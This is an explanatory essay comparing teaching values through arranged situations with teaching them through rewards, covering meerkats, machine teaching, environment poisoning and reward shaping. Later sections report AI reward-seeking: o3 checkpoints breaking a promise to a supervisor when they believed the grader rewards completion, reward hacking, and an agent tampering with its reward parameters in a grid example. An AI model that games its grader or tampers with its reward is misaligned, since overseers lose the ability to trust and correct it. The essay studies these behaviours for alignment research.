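# Shaping values by arranging situations instead of delivering rewards

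## Two ways to teach a value

Teachers shape what a learner comes to care about in two broad ways. They can respond to what the learner does, with praise, food, punishment or a numerical score. Or they can choose what the learner encounters, including the surroundings, the order of tasks, companions, tools and reading. Parents and schools mix the two without much thought. People who train computer programs have to be more deliberate, because they must design all of a program's training. Zoologists, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied the two methods, mostly under different names.

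### Meerkats and scorpions

Wild meerkats in the Kalahari are an unusually clear example of teaching by arranging situations. Young pups live almost entirely on food that older members of the group bring them, yet by three months they feed themselves, on prey that includes dangerous scorpions. *Teaching in Wild Meerkats* (Thornton and McAuliffe, 2006) showed that adults prepare them for this in stages. An adult normally eats its catch at once. Around young pups, it tends to kill or disable the prey first, often removing the sting if the prey is a scorpion, and it hands over more prey intact as the pups grow. The science reporter Susan Milius wrote that in more than 2,000 feedings, 65 percent of the prey given to the youngest pups was alive, compared with almost 90 percent for the oldest.

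The adults decide this from a pup's begging call, which changes with age, rather than from its skill. When the researchers played recordings of older pups to groups with young ones, the adults brought live prey that the pups could not yet handle. Playing young pups' calls to groups with older pups had the opposite effect. Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Lessons from animal teaching*, also describe adults adjusting to the pup's response by nudging prey that it ignores, fetching back prey that escapes, and disabling prey further if the pup struggles. Adults spend time on this and sometimes lose the meal.

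Thornton and McAuliffe tested whether the pups learn anything from it by giving some of them live, stingless scorpions and others hard-boiled egg. After three days, every pup in the scorpion group subdued a fresh live scorpion, while two-thirds of the egg group let theirs escape. Hoppitt and colleagues report that pups given live scorpions had the same advantage over siblings given dead ones. This comparison is more informative because the siblings had also tasted scorpion but hadn't practiced subduing live ones.

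The terms for this kind of teaching come from Caro and Hauser's *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* (1992), which predates the experiment. Their definition doesn't require an intention to teach. An animal teaches if it changes its behaviour only when a naive pupil is present, is worse off for doing so or at least gains nothing right away, and thereby helps the pupil learn sooner or better than it otherwise would. They sorted the known candidates into "opportunity teaching", where adults give the young a chance to practise, and "coaching", where adults encourage or punish what the young do. The meerkats use opportunity teaching, whereas an adult that nipped a pup for grabbing a scorpion by the wrong end would be coaching.

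Later cases fit these two categories badly, as Hoppitt and colleagues point out. An ant of the species *Temnothorax albipennis* that knows where food is will lead a nest-mate there, taking four times as long as it would alone and running on only when the follower taps it. Pied babblers, a group-living bird, make a purring call when they feed their nestlings, and later use the call to lead the young to food or away from danger. Neither animal is exactly setting up practice, or rewarding or punishing a performance in the ordinary way. Hoppitt and colleagues suggest describing what the teacher does separately from how the pupil learns. This advice is useful beyond animal teaching, because "arranging a situation" describes what a teacher does without specifying how the pupil learns from it.

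The pups acquired a skill, but nobody showed that they came to want anything new. Computer science has more exact language for asking whether a learner's wants have changed.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example, the public civility game. A simulated agent travels from home to work each day and finds garbage blocking its way. It can throw the garbage aside, which hurts another agent if the garbage hits it, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer.

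The agent is the learner. A state is a description of the moment: where both agents stand, where the garbage lies. An action is one of the moves open to the agent. The dynamics, which technical papers call the transition function, are the rule that determines which state follows from each action, so that garbage thrown towards a neighbour hits the neighbour. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action. The policy is the learner's own rule for choosing an action in each state. In symbols, the designer supplies states S, actions A, dynamics T and a reward function R, and the learner looks for the policy π that makes

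E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

as large as possible. Here E means the average over chance events, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the agent learns to use the bin. Has it acquired the value of civility? Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues hold that values are more than preferences over actions, because they concern what is good and what ought to be promoted. A more modest definition suits pups, children and programs alike: a value is a disposition to pursue or avoid something that also guides behaviour in situations the teacher did not arrange. Compliance is the wanted behaviour for as long as the teacher's rewards or arrangements are in force. An agent that uses the bin on its training street and pelts strangers on the next one was only complying, and no amount of watching it on the training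 street would have revealed this. (Reinforcement learning also has a technical sense of "value", the total reward that a policy can expect from a given state onwards. It has nothing to do with morals.)

### Where a teacher can step in

Someone who wants the agent to be civil can work in four places.

- The reward function: add points for using the bin, or subtract them for hitting a neighbour.
- The dynamics: make the garbage too heavy to throw, so that the rude move stops working while every reward stays as it was.
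- The choice and order of situations: start with the bin beside the garbage and move it further off as the agent improves, or vary the street from day to day. A chosen order or mix of this kind is a curriculum.
- Examples and documents: show the agent recordings of others using the bin or, if it can read, give it stories about people who do.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues change only the reward. The other examples are variations on their street. Work on the dynamics or the choice of situations is called environment design.

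The four places are less separate than a list makes them look. One of the simplest learning rules in the field, called REINFORCE, shows why. In its one-step form, the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r, and then changes its internal settings θ by

Δθ = α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction of change that makes this action more likely in this state, and α is a small step size. The reward r determines how far the settings move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one. If r is always zero, the settings never change, however the teacher lays out the street. So in reinforcement learning, an arranged situation still works through some reward. A reward also has no effect if the learner never reaches the state or never tries the action that would earn it.

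The meerkats are an example of this. The adult only chooses which scorpion the pup faces and doesn't reward good technique. The reward comes from the scorpion, which the pup eats if it wins and which runs off if it loses. Both ways of teaching therefore involve reward, and they differ in whether the teacher changes the reward function or everything else while keeping the other fixed.

Demonstrations and documents count as arranged situations only in a broad sense. A demonstration shows the learner the answer instead of letting it find the answer through practice. In its first phase of training (pre-training), a language model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusts to its errors. Its guesses don't change the text that follows, so it takes no actions that have consequences. *Making alignment a law of the universe*, a forum essay, extends the word "environment" to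 cover this case by treating the training text as the model's universe and the regularities in the text as its laws. If much of the text described machines that reverse gravity, the model would treat reversing gravity as an ordinary option when it planned a rocket. The essay argues that scheming and deception are ordinary options now for the same reason, and it proposes rewriting the text so that decent conduct becomes the useful pattern to learn. No experiment backs this proposal, and results from simulated streets may not carry over to text, or the other way round.

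### "Ethical environments" that change the reward

The word "environment" is also misleading when it refers to a reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe their method as designing an environment in which an agent learns to behave ethically, but they design a reward. One reward function scores the agent's own task, another scores how ethically it behaves, and the method merges them so that ethics takes priority.

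Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, go further and call their approach "environment-centered", in contrast to "agent-centered" work that tunes ethical rewards by hand. Their finished environment gives each agent the reward

R₀ + w · Rₑ

where R₀ scores the agent's own task and Rₑ adds a bonus for praiseworthy acts to a penalty for blameworthy ones. The algorithm first computes how the agents would behave if ethics always came first. It then searches for a weight w just large enough to make that behaviour the agents' best option, since too large a weight can stop them from learning their own tasks at all. They tried it on a gathering game in which the agents have to help one another if the whole population is to survive. The states, the actions and the dynamics are the same afterwards as before.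 In Caro and Hauser's terms this is coaching, with the coach's strictness computed automatically.

The usage is reasonable, because the formal definition of an environment includes the reward function, and the designers wanted something they could give to outsiders whose learning algorithms they did not know. But anyone looking for evidence about arranged situations has to check what a paper's experiments varied, because the title may not make this clear.

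### Dewey and Turing

"We never educate directly, but indirectly by means of the environment," the American philosopher John Dewey wrote in 1916 in *The School as a Special Environment*, a section of his book *Democracy and Education*. Adults who do not design a learner's surroundings leave that education to chance.

In *The Social Environment*, another section of *Democracy and Education*, Dewey made a distinction close to the one between compliance and value. Setting up conditions that produce the right visible behaviour is the first step. The process is complete when the learner has become a partner in a shared activity and feels its success as a personal success. Later researchers study this kind of learning, through a growing part in a group's real work, as apprenticeship. In a later chapter, Dewey criticised tangible rewards, arguing that hope of reward and dread of punishment leave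 many of a person's capacities untouched, or reduce them to means of getting pleasure and avoiding pain. These are philosophical arguments, and Dewey offered no measurements to support them.

In the 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then educating it, and warned that punishments and rewards could be only part of that education. If the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. Twenty yes-or-no signals can pick out at most 2²⁰ possible lessons, about a million, which is too few to specify the text of a poem. Turing imagined a pupil who had to discover a poem's text by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and who would take many blows before finding it. Turing's remedy was a language for giving the machine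 instructions. His argument therefore counts against relying on reward alone, but it gives only weak support to Dewey's emphasis on surroundings.

### What reward does to a learner

How much the choice of method matters depends on what a reward is, and there are two readings.

The more familiar way to teach a value assumes that the learner comes to want reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues follow common practice in treating the reward function as expressing the agent's objective. If that is right, teaching a value means writing it down correctly as a reward function, and situations only give the learner somewhere to practise.

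On the other reading, reward is a force that shapes whatever the learner comes to want. In the learning rule above, reward multiplies a change in the learner, and nothing in the rule requires the learner to have any notion of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls a well-known case in which a video game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The coin was on the right during training, so running right led to reward as reliably as seeking the coin did, and the reward strengthened both equally. A bigger reward for the coin would not have changed this, but moving the coin around would have, because running right would no longer have reliably led to reward. If reward is a force of this kind, the situation determines which habits it can strengthen, so a teacher needs to attend to the situation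 as well as the reward function.

The correct reading may differ between learners. A simulated agent on a street starts with no concept of reward, but a language model has read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about pleasing a grader can therefore appear early in training, and reward can strengthen them as it can any other thought.

Højmark and colleagues looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader (the automatic process that scores the model's work) that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two. They then gave the copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late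 version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The earlier version did so 40 and 24 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewards.

That is decent evidence that reward can become a goal, but it does not show that this usually happens. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, a language model whose makers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

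A theoretical result in *Physics of RL*, a forum post, would be a problem for teaching by arranging situations, if it holds. In the post's toy model, a learner can succeed either through a skill specific to each task or by reasoning about what the grader wants. Each specific skill helps mainly on its own task, while reasoning about the grader helps on all of them. If that reasoning carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, and gives some advantage on average, adding more varied tasks makes it more likely to become the dominant strategy, even if it starts out rare. More variety is the obvious remedy for the agent that ran right, but in this model it would favour the shortcut that works on every task. The post presents this as a hypothesis and lists strong assumptions behind it, including that improving at a task through one approach does not improve the other.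 Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has since set out a framework for measuring such pressures in real training runs.

### What the evidence has to settle

A learner that wants reward has a motive for reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. Arranging situations might remove that motive, or it might only give the learner a different process to tamper with, the one that arranges the situations. The meerkats are a reason for caution, because sounds from a loudspeaker were enough to make the adults teach the wrong lesson.

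The two ways of teaching can also be compared by their expressiveness, the range of behaviours or values each can produce. A designer who can rebuild the street but not change the rewards can produce some behaviours and presumably not others. The same is true of a designer who can change the rewards but not the street. Whether one range contains the other is a mathematical question.

Generalization concerns how the agent behaves outside the situations its teacher arranged. An agent that learned to use a bin where its teacher put one might litter where there are no bins, or where the neighbour is a stranger. The o3 result shows how hard this is to predict from behaviour in training, because a model that shares its developers' aims and a model that seeks the grader's approval act alike whenever the grader approves of what the developers want.

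Persistence concerns what remains after the teacher has gone. A reward can stop suddenly, whereas scaffolding, the psychologists' term for help that shrinks as the learner improves, is designed to end gradually. A meerkat pup receives something like this before it faces an intact scorpion on its own. But the pup was hungry throughout and would have wanted scorpions whoever raised it. It is much less clear that an arrangement that fades in this way can leave a learner with a want it didn't have at the start.

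## What each way can express: results from theory

For simple learners, mathematicians can compute what the learner will do after any change to its rewards or surroundings. They can therefore work out which behaviours each kind of teacher can produce, and how difficult each is to produce. The teacher who controls rewards does better at the narrow task of getting a learner to adopt one chosen policy. But that result assumes that many things a real teacher could change stay fixed, and it concerns what the learner does, which may have little to do with what it wants.

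### Two examples instead of a thousand

The clearest results about choosing situations come from machine teaching, the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target (Zhu, 2015, *Machine Teaching*). The teacher already knows the target but has to convey it to a learner that can learn only from examples.

In Zhu's main illustration, a learner has to find the threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". It adopts any threshold that fits all the examples it has seen. Zhu asks how many examples it needs to get within ε of the true threshold.

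If the examples arrive at random, the learner needs about 1/ε of them to reach an error of ε. With n random points, the typical gap between neighbours is 1/n, and the learner cannot tell where the threshold lies between the last "no" and the first "yes". A learner that asks questions can ask about the midpoint, discard half the scale, and repeat, which takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. *Interactive Machine Learning*, a 2025 text that restates these two rates, calls this an exponential speedup. A teacher needs two examples however small ε is: a "no" just below the threshold and a "yes" just above it. For an error of 0.001, *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) puts the three figures at roughly 1,000, 10 and 2.

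In this example, the true threshold fixes the feedback (the label) for every point, and the teacher only picks which points the learner sees. Zhu and colleagues call such a teacher honest, as opposed to a lying teacher, who may attach any label to any point. An honest teacher corresponds to someone who arranges situations without changing the reward function.

Two examples also determine the learner's answer for almost every unseen point on the scale. It generalizes this well because it considers only explanations that use a single threshold. The video game agent that ran right had at least two possible explanations, and moving the coin would have distinguished them. But nobody has a complete list of the explanations possible for a large neural network, so nobody can say how many different levels would be enough to separate them all.

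### Lessons fit particular learners

To find a lesson this short, the teacher has to know how the learner learns. In general form, the teacher looks for the training set D that makes

risk(θ̂) + η · cost(D), where θ̂ = A(D)

as small as possible. A is the learner's algorithm and θ̂ is what the learner ends up believing. The risk measures how far that is from the target, the cost measures how long or demanding the lesson is, and η sets how much the cost matters. The teacher must run every candidate lesson through A to see what it would produce. Even simple versions of this problem are NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for them would also solve a long list of other famously difficult problems.

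Zhu and colleagues show how a lesson can misfire on a slightly different learner. Suppose the learner must find the slope θ of the line y = θx from a single point. Many statistical learners are cautious and shrink their estimates towards zero. This one concludes that

θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ)

where λ measures its caution. The target slope is 1. For a learner with λ = 1, the teacher can show the point (1, 2), which lies well above the line, and the learner's caution brings its estimate down to exactly 1. A learner with λ = 2 concludes from the same point that the slope is 2/3. With no caution at all, it would conclude that the slope is 2.

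The point (1, 2) is false, since the true line passes through (1, 1). An honest teacher has to choose a point on the line, so the learner with λ = 1 arrives at x²/(x² + 1), which is 0.5 for x = 1 and 0.99 for x = 10. By choosing extreme situations, with large x, the honest teacher can bring the learner as close to the target as it likes, but never exactly to it. A teacher who controls the feedback can reach the target exactly with an ordinary x.

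By the same arithmetic, teaching a class is harder than tutoring, because one lesson cannot in general be perfect for students with different λ. A teacher who doesn't know a student's λ cannot teach the slope exactly with any finite set of examples, but can learn something about λ by pausing to ask the student for a prediction.

With people, the gains have been small. Zhu reports an experiment in which volunteers learned to sort items on either side of a threshold. One group studied examples that a computer had chosen using a model of human memory, and the other studied random ones. The first group got 72.5 percent of the test items right, and the second got 69.8 percent. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than that between two examples and a thousand. People have imperfect memories, and the computer's model of human memory was only approximate.

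Human teachers don't settle on the two-example lesson either. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu had people teach a threshold to a robot and observed three strategies. One fitted a rival principle, curriculum learning, in which the teacher starts with easy cases and moves on to harder ones. The order of examples makes no difference to a learner that studies them all at once, as the threshold learner does, but it can matter a great deal to one that changes after every example. Most reinforcement learners change as they go, and designers of simulated worlds now choose their curricula automatically, for instance by regret, the gap between the reward a learner received and the reward it could have received.

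### Paying a child to come home

Teaching a policy is harder than teaching a threshold because each action affects what the learner meets next. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, use the example of a child walking home from school. The child likes both home and the park, and if left alone, goes to the park and stays there. The parents cannot make the child go home, but they can offer rewards at places along the way, such as money for a snack.

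In the formal model, the parents add an incentive Δ(s) to the child's own reward in each state s. No incentive may be negative, each has a maximum size, and the expected total must stay within a budget. In their simulations, Zhang and Parkes set the budget high enough for the parents to get the child to visit the park and then come home, but usually too low to get the child to come straight home.

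The difficulty of the parents' calculation depends on what they want. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) showed that if they have one route in mind and know what the child likes, the calculation is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. If they would accept many routes and want the best one within their budget, the problem becomes NP-hard. Zhang and Parkes proved this by showing that it contains the knapsack problem, in which a hiker must choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit.

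Usually the parents won't know exactly what the child likes. Zhang and Parkes propose that the parents guess, offer incentives that would work if the guess were right, and watch what the child does. If the child doesn't act as they expected, the parents can discard that guess and every other guess that conflicts with what they saw. The best version of the method needed fewer than seven rounds on average in simulated problems with up to 16 states.

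Zhang and Parkes regarded incentives as one of several ways to influence a learner, and mentioned another, putting a door in a wall. A year later, *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) put all these ways into one framework. The learner's decision is f(θ, e), where θ is its preferences and abilities, e is its environment, and f is its way of deciding. The teacher can make limited changes to e. These include rewards, such as gold stars for checking one's answers, as well as other changes, such as placing obstacles in a robot's path or rearranging a web page.

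Two assumptions in this framework matter for teaching. The first is that θ and f never change, and the second is that the learner responds to each environment without considering how its behaviour might affect what the teacher does next. A child who notices that lingering in the park makes a parent offer more for coming home breaks the second assumption. Zhang and colleagues find that a forward-looking learner, if patient enough, will still end up doing what the teacher wants when the teacher has a single target behaviour and the learner prefers any of the teacher's changes to no change.

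### The same choice, changed in two ways

A small worked example shows how changes to rewards and changes to dynamics compare. A learner keeps returning to a fork. If it shares, it receives 1. If it grabs, it receives 2. Either way, its next step brings it back to the fork. The learner discounts by 0.9 per step, so a reward of r at every step is worth

r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r

Always sharing is worth 10 and always grabbing is worth 20, so the learner grabs.

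A teacher who controls the rewards can add 1.1 to the reward for sharing, which raises it to 2.1, for a total of 21. Subtracting 1.1 from the reward for grabbing also works, because it lowers that reward to 0.9, for a total of 9.

A teacher who controls only the dynamics cannot change the rewards of 1 and 2, but can make grabbing lead into a side path where the learner spends two unrewarded steps before returning to the fork. Grabbing then earns 2 only on every third step, so it is worth 2/(1 − 0.9³), or about 7.4, which is less than sharing is worth. One unrewarded step would be too few, because grabbing would then be worth 2/(1 − 0.9²), or about 10.5.

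| Change | Sharing is worth | Grabbing is worth | The learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | grabs |
| Add 1.1 to sharing | 21 | 20 | shares |
| Take 1.1 from grabbing | 10 | 9 | shares |
| One unpaid step after grabbing | 10 | 10.5 | grabs |
| Two unpaid steps after grabbing | 10 | 7.4 | shares |
| Every step pays 1, under any dynamics | 10 | 10 | has no preference |

The last row matters most for expressiveness. Changes to the dynamics can only use differences that the reward function already contains. The side path works because it is a worse place to be than the fork. If every step gives the same reward wherever the learner is, every route is worth the same, so no arrangement of routes gives the learner a reason to prefer one action to another.

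The side path, unlike the bonus, also depends on the learner's patience. With a discount of γ, two unpaid steps make sharing the better choice only if 1 + γ + γ² is more than 2, which requires γ above about 0.62. If γ is 0.5 or less, no unpaid path is long enough, because the extra 1 from grabbing now is worth at least as much as all the later reward the learner would miss. A bonus of 1.1 makes sharing the better choice at any discount.

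The side path does better than the bonus on cost, however. The teacher has to pay the bonus at every step for as long as the learner shares, a discounted total of 11. A teacher with a budget of 10 couldn't afford this bonus, or any smaller one that would work. The side path costs nothing once the learner shares, because the learner never enters it. The fine also costs nothing then, but Zhang and Parkes rule out fines.

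### One guarantee and one condition

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, proved general versions of these results. They write about an attacker who tampers with a learner's environment to make it adopt a target policy, but the same mathematics applies to teaching. They assume that the learner maximises its average reward per step and that every state keeps recurring whatever the learner does. The teacher succeeds if the target policy beats every other policy by at least ε.

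There are usually far too many other policies to check. With 100 states and two actions, there are about 10³⁰. Rakhsha and colleagues show that the teacher needs to check only the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state, of which there are 100 in this example.

This makes the result for rewards easy to see. Take a neighbour that uses action a in state s where the target uses something else. Suppose the neighbour earns ρ′ per step on average, the target earns ρ, and the neighbour spends a fraction μ of its time in s. The teacher lowers the reward for taking a in s by

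(ρ′ − ρ + ε) / μ

The neighbour's average falls by ρ′ − ρ + ε, to exactly ε below the target's. The target's average doesn't change, because the target never takes a in s. Each neighbour differs from the target in its own way, so the teacher can correct each one without affecting the others, and can skip any whose average is already at least ε below the target's. At the fork, ρ′ is 2, ρ is 1 and μ is 1, so a margin of 0.1 gives the fine of 1.1. A teacher can therefore always make the target policy the best one by changing rewards.

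Changing the dynamics comes with no such guarantee. A policy's average reward must lie between the lowest and highest rewards, so no change to the dynamics can make two policies' average rewards differ by more than that range. If all rewards are equal, or differ by no more than ε, the task is impossible.

When rewards do vary enough, Rakhsha and colleagues give a method. The teacher first finds the state from which the target policy is expected to do worst. For each action that would draw the learner away from the target policy, the teacher then raises the probability that the action leads to that state. Every possible transition stays possible, though some may become very unlikely. The target policy's own actions lead where they did before, so the changes don't affect a learner that follows it.

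The recipe is sure to work if the sink is bad enough. For every tempting action, the teacher takes the target action's immediate reward minus the tempting action's, then adds how much better the learner's prospects are after the target action than in the sink. The sink is bad enough if each of these sums, less a small correction for the transitions that must stay possible, is at least the margin ε multiplied by one plus the longest average travel time between any two states under the target policy. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a teacher who can't meet it may still find another arrangement that works.

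The fork shows the core of the comparison, although it breaks the assumption that every state recurs. Grabbing gains 1 immediately. A learner at the start of the two-step side path misses the reward of 1 that sharing would have given on each step, so it loses 2, more than the gain from grabbing. With a one-step path it loses 1, so the two choices tie under average reward. With discounting, grabbing came out slightly ahead, at 10.5 against 10, because the loss comes one step after the gain.

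Rakhsha and colleagues also ran a simulation with four states in a row and two actions, left and right. Two states gave a reward of 0.5, one gave −0.5, and they varied the reward in the fourth. An action worked as intended 90 percent of the time and otherwise sent the learner to a random state. The target was to go right in every state. As they raised the margin from 0 to 1, changing the rewards always worked but required larger changes, while changing the dynamics stopped working above 0.85. In a version with 100 states, computing the smallest change that worked took less than a second for rewards and more than two and a half minutes for dynamics.

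The teacher in these results needs to know the environment exactly but doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm, which is the reverse of machine teaching. The learner's total reward only has to fall short of the best policy's by an amount that grows more slowly than time. If the teacher alters only what happens after departures from the target, the average size of the changes over time falls towards zero as the learner stops departing. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, covers learners that discount future rewards and finds that changing rewards and dynamics together can require less overall change than changing either alone.

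In this setting, changes to reward can express strictly more than changes to dynamics. But the comparison slightly favors rewards, because the theorem allows rewards of any size, positive or negative, while probabilities cannot exceed 1 and the states keep their existing rewards. If incentives are capped and fines are ruled out, as in the case of the child and the park, the guarantee for rewards no longer holds either.

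The theorem is also about choices, and sometimes a teacher cares only about outcomes. Someone with full control of the dynamics could rebuild the fork so that both branches lead to sharing. Any learner would then share under any rewards, including constant ones, but this would teach it nothing, since it could keep choosing the branch it associates with grabbing.

### Tasks that no reward can capture

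The guarantee covers a single target policy, but teachers often want something looser or more complicated. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three other kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of a learner's possible paths through its states. For each kind, they found cases that cannot be captured by a Markov reward, which depends only on the present step. They also gave algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward when one exists and report when none does.

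One of their examples has the logic of "one or the other, but not a mixture", and can be pictured as driving. A learner repeatedly passes two junctions in turn, keeping to the left or the right at each. The teacher accepts either side, as long as the learner uses the same one at both junctions. Of the four policies, left-left and right-right are acceptable and the two mixtures are not.

Suppose some reward function made both acceptable policies, left-left and right-right, better than both mixtures. The two acceptable policies have the same neighbours, the two mixtures, because each mixture differs from each acceptable policy at one junction. A policy that beats all its neighbours beats every other policy, so left-left and right-right would each have to beat the other. That is impossible, so no such reward function exists. The teacher can reward only left-left or only right-right, but either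 choice demands more than the teacher wanted.

Changing the dynamics doesn't overcome this limit on reward. The argument doesn't depend on where the actions lead, so rerouting the roads between the junctions wouldn't help. Changing what the learner can see would help. If the road carried a mark showing which side the learner used last, the teacher could reward matching the mark, and the learner would then keep to whichever side it started on. This rule depends only on the present step because the mark records the relevant part of the past. The mark is part of the situation, so in this case arranging the situation expands what a reward can express.

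### Rewards that leave the best policy alone

Some changes to the reward function have no effect on which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a large family of them in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The teacher gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the learner moves from s to s′ adds the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Most of these bonuses cancel along any path. The learner receives γΦ(s′) on arriving in s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it. Because the loss comes one step later, discounting makes the two equal. Only the potential of the starting state remains, which is the same for every policy. At the fork, a potential of 10 adds 9 − 10 = −1 to both sharing and grabbing. Sharing is then worth 0 and grabbing 10, so the learner still grabs.

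Potential-based shaping is meant to speed up learning. If potentials rise towards a distant goal, the learner gets encouragement at every step and doesn't have to find the goal by luck. The cancelling matters because cruder encouragement can backfire. Ng and colleagues recall a simulated cyclist that received a bonus for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, and learned to ride in circles. With potentials, the gains and losses over each lap would have cancelled out. They also proved that, conversely, any bonus of another form changes the best policy for some dynamics and some original rewards.

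So a teacher must use a bonus outside this family to change the learner's choice at the fork, but should stay inside it if the aim is only to help the learner find what it already has reason to do. Counting reward functions is also a poor way to measure expressiveness, since infinitely many of them lead to the same behaviour.

### After the teacher goes

These theorems all identify the best policy for a learner in a changed environment and assume that the learner will find it. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, where decisions are f(θ, e), a successful lesson changes e but leaves the preferences in θ unchanged, whether the teacher offers rewards or moves walls.

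If the teacher removes the side path, sharing is worth 10 and grabbing is worth 20 again. A learner that makes a new plan will then go back to grabbing, just as it will if the teacher withdraws the bonus. So by the definition used here, the learner that shared at the altered fork was complying, and neither kind of teacher had given it a value. A learner that acts from habit might go on sharing for some time, but that depends on how it learns, which these theorems leave out by design.

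These results also leave out unfamiliar situations. In this mathematics, a policy is a complete list of states with an action for each, so the learner never faces a state it has not met in some form. A second fork in another town would be another entry on the list, with its own rewards to adjust. The threshold learner did apply its lesson to new cases, but that lesson was a belief about where a line falls.

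Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2020), in *Environment Shaping in Reinforcement Learning using State Abstraction*, do prove that a lesson can survive a return to the original environment. An expert redesigns the learner's world to make a good plan easier to find, by changing the rewards, the dynamics or both. The expert starts from a simplified description of the world and a plan that works nearly as well as possible in the real one, and builds a training world in which this plan wins clearly. When the learner goes back to the original world, what it loses by following the policy it has learned is at most

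ε_V + (R_max / (1 − γ)) · (ε_opt / δ)

Here ε_V is how far the expert's plan falls short of the best one in the original world, and R_max is the largest possible reward. In the training world, ε_opt is how far the learner falls short of the best plan, and δ is the margin by which the expert's plan beats the alternatives. A good plan, a wide margin and a well-trained learner all make the loss small.

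They tested the method on a game in which an agent moves along a row of 15 cells. A star at the far end is worth 1. Nearer the agent are a plus sign worth 0.04, which reappears each time the agent collects it, and a dot that gives or takes 0.1 at random. Heading for the star is the best plan, but agents trained on the original game tended to settle for something nearer, such as the plus sign. The full game has 15⁴ states (about 50,000), but the expert's simplified version tracked only the agent and the star, which left 225. Over 30 runs, agents trained in the redesigned game did better than both agents trained in the original and agents given potential-based bonuses, which were hard to choose well because the dot made the rewards so noisy. The redesign altered rewards as well as dynamics, so the experiment doesn't show what changing the dynamics alone could have achieved.

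The lesson lasts in this case because the original world also rewards it. The same was true for the meerkat pups, since scorpions are worth eating whether or not an adult has removed the sting. But the teacher at the fork wants the learner to share, which the original world doesn't reward. In that world, sharing earns 10 less than the best plan, out of a possible 20, so ε_V is 10. The theorem then guarantees only that the learner will lose not much more than half of what it could have had.

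## Can the learner corrupt the lesson?

The theorems about rewards and dynamics assume that the learner accepts whatever the teacher sets up, but a more capable learner might be able to change it. Rewards seem easier to tamper with than dynamics, because something has to compute and deliver them. The formal theory of tampering starts with rewards.

### Tampering with a reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward a designer intends from the reward an agent observes. Usually, a program computes the observed reward from information supplied by sensors, and often a person corrects the program. An agent tampers with the reward function if it alters the program or interferes with the corrections. It tampers with the inputs if it feeds the program false information. Reward hacking is a wider category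 that includes cases without tampering, such as the simulated cyclist that earned reward its designers never intended by riding in circles.

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. These are graphs of cause and effect with a square for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for each reward and a circle for everything else. An arrow from X into a decision means the agent knows X when it decides, and any other arrow from X to Y means X can affect Y. Influencing X can help the agent only if the arrows lead from one of its decisions, through X, to a reward. If no such path exists, the agent has no reason to influence X, however capable it is. If one exists, the agent may have a reason, but the diagram alone isn't enough to tell.

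Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it observes the reward

R = θ_d · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r · (rocks in the goal area)

The designer wants θ_d to be 1 and θ_r to be −1, but the program starts with the signs reversed. A user standing on the grid will correct both numbers if the agent comes by. The agent can also flip the sign of either number by stepping on a particular tile. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the correct settings give a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, while setting both numbers to 1 gives 2. So an ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by setting both to 1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds.

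### Judging plans by the present reward

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function. An ordinary agent at time k adds up R(Sₜ; θₜ) over future times t, scoring each future state Sₜ with the function in force at that time. The modified agent adds up R(Sₜ; θₖ), scoring every future state with its current function. It gains nothing by flipping the numbers, because its current function would still count each diamond as −1.

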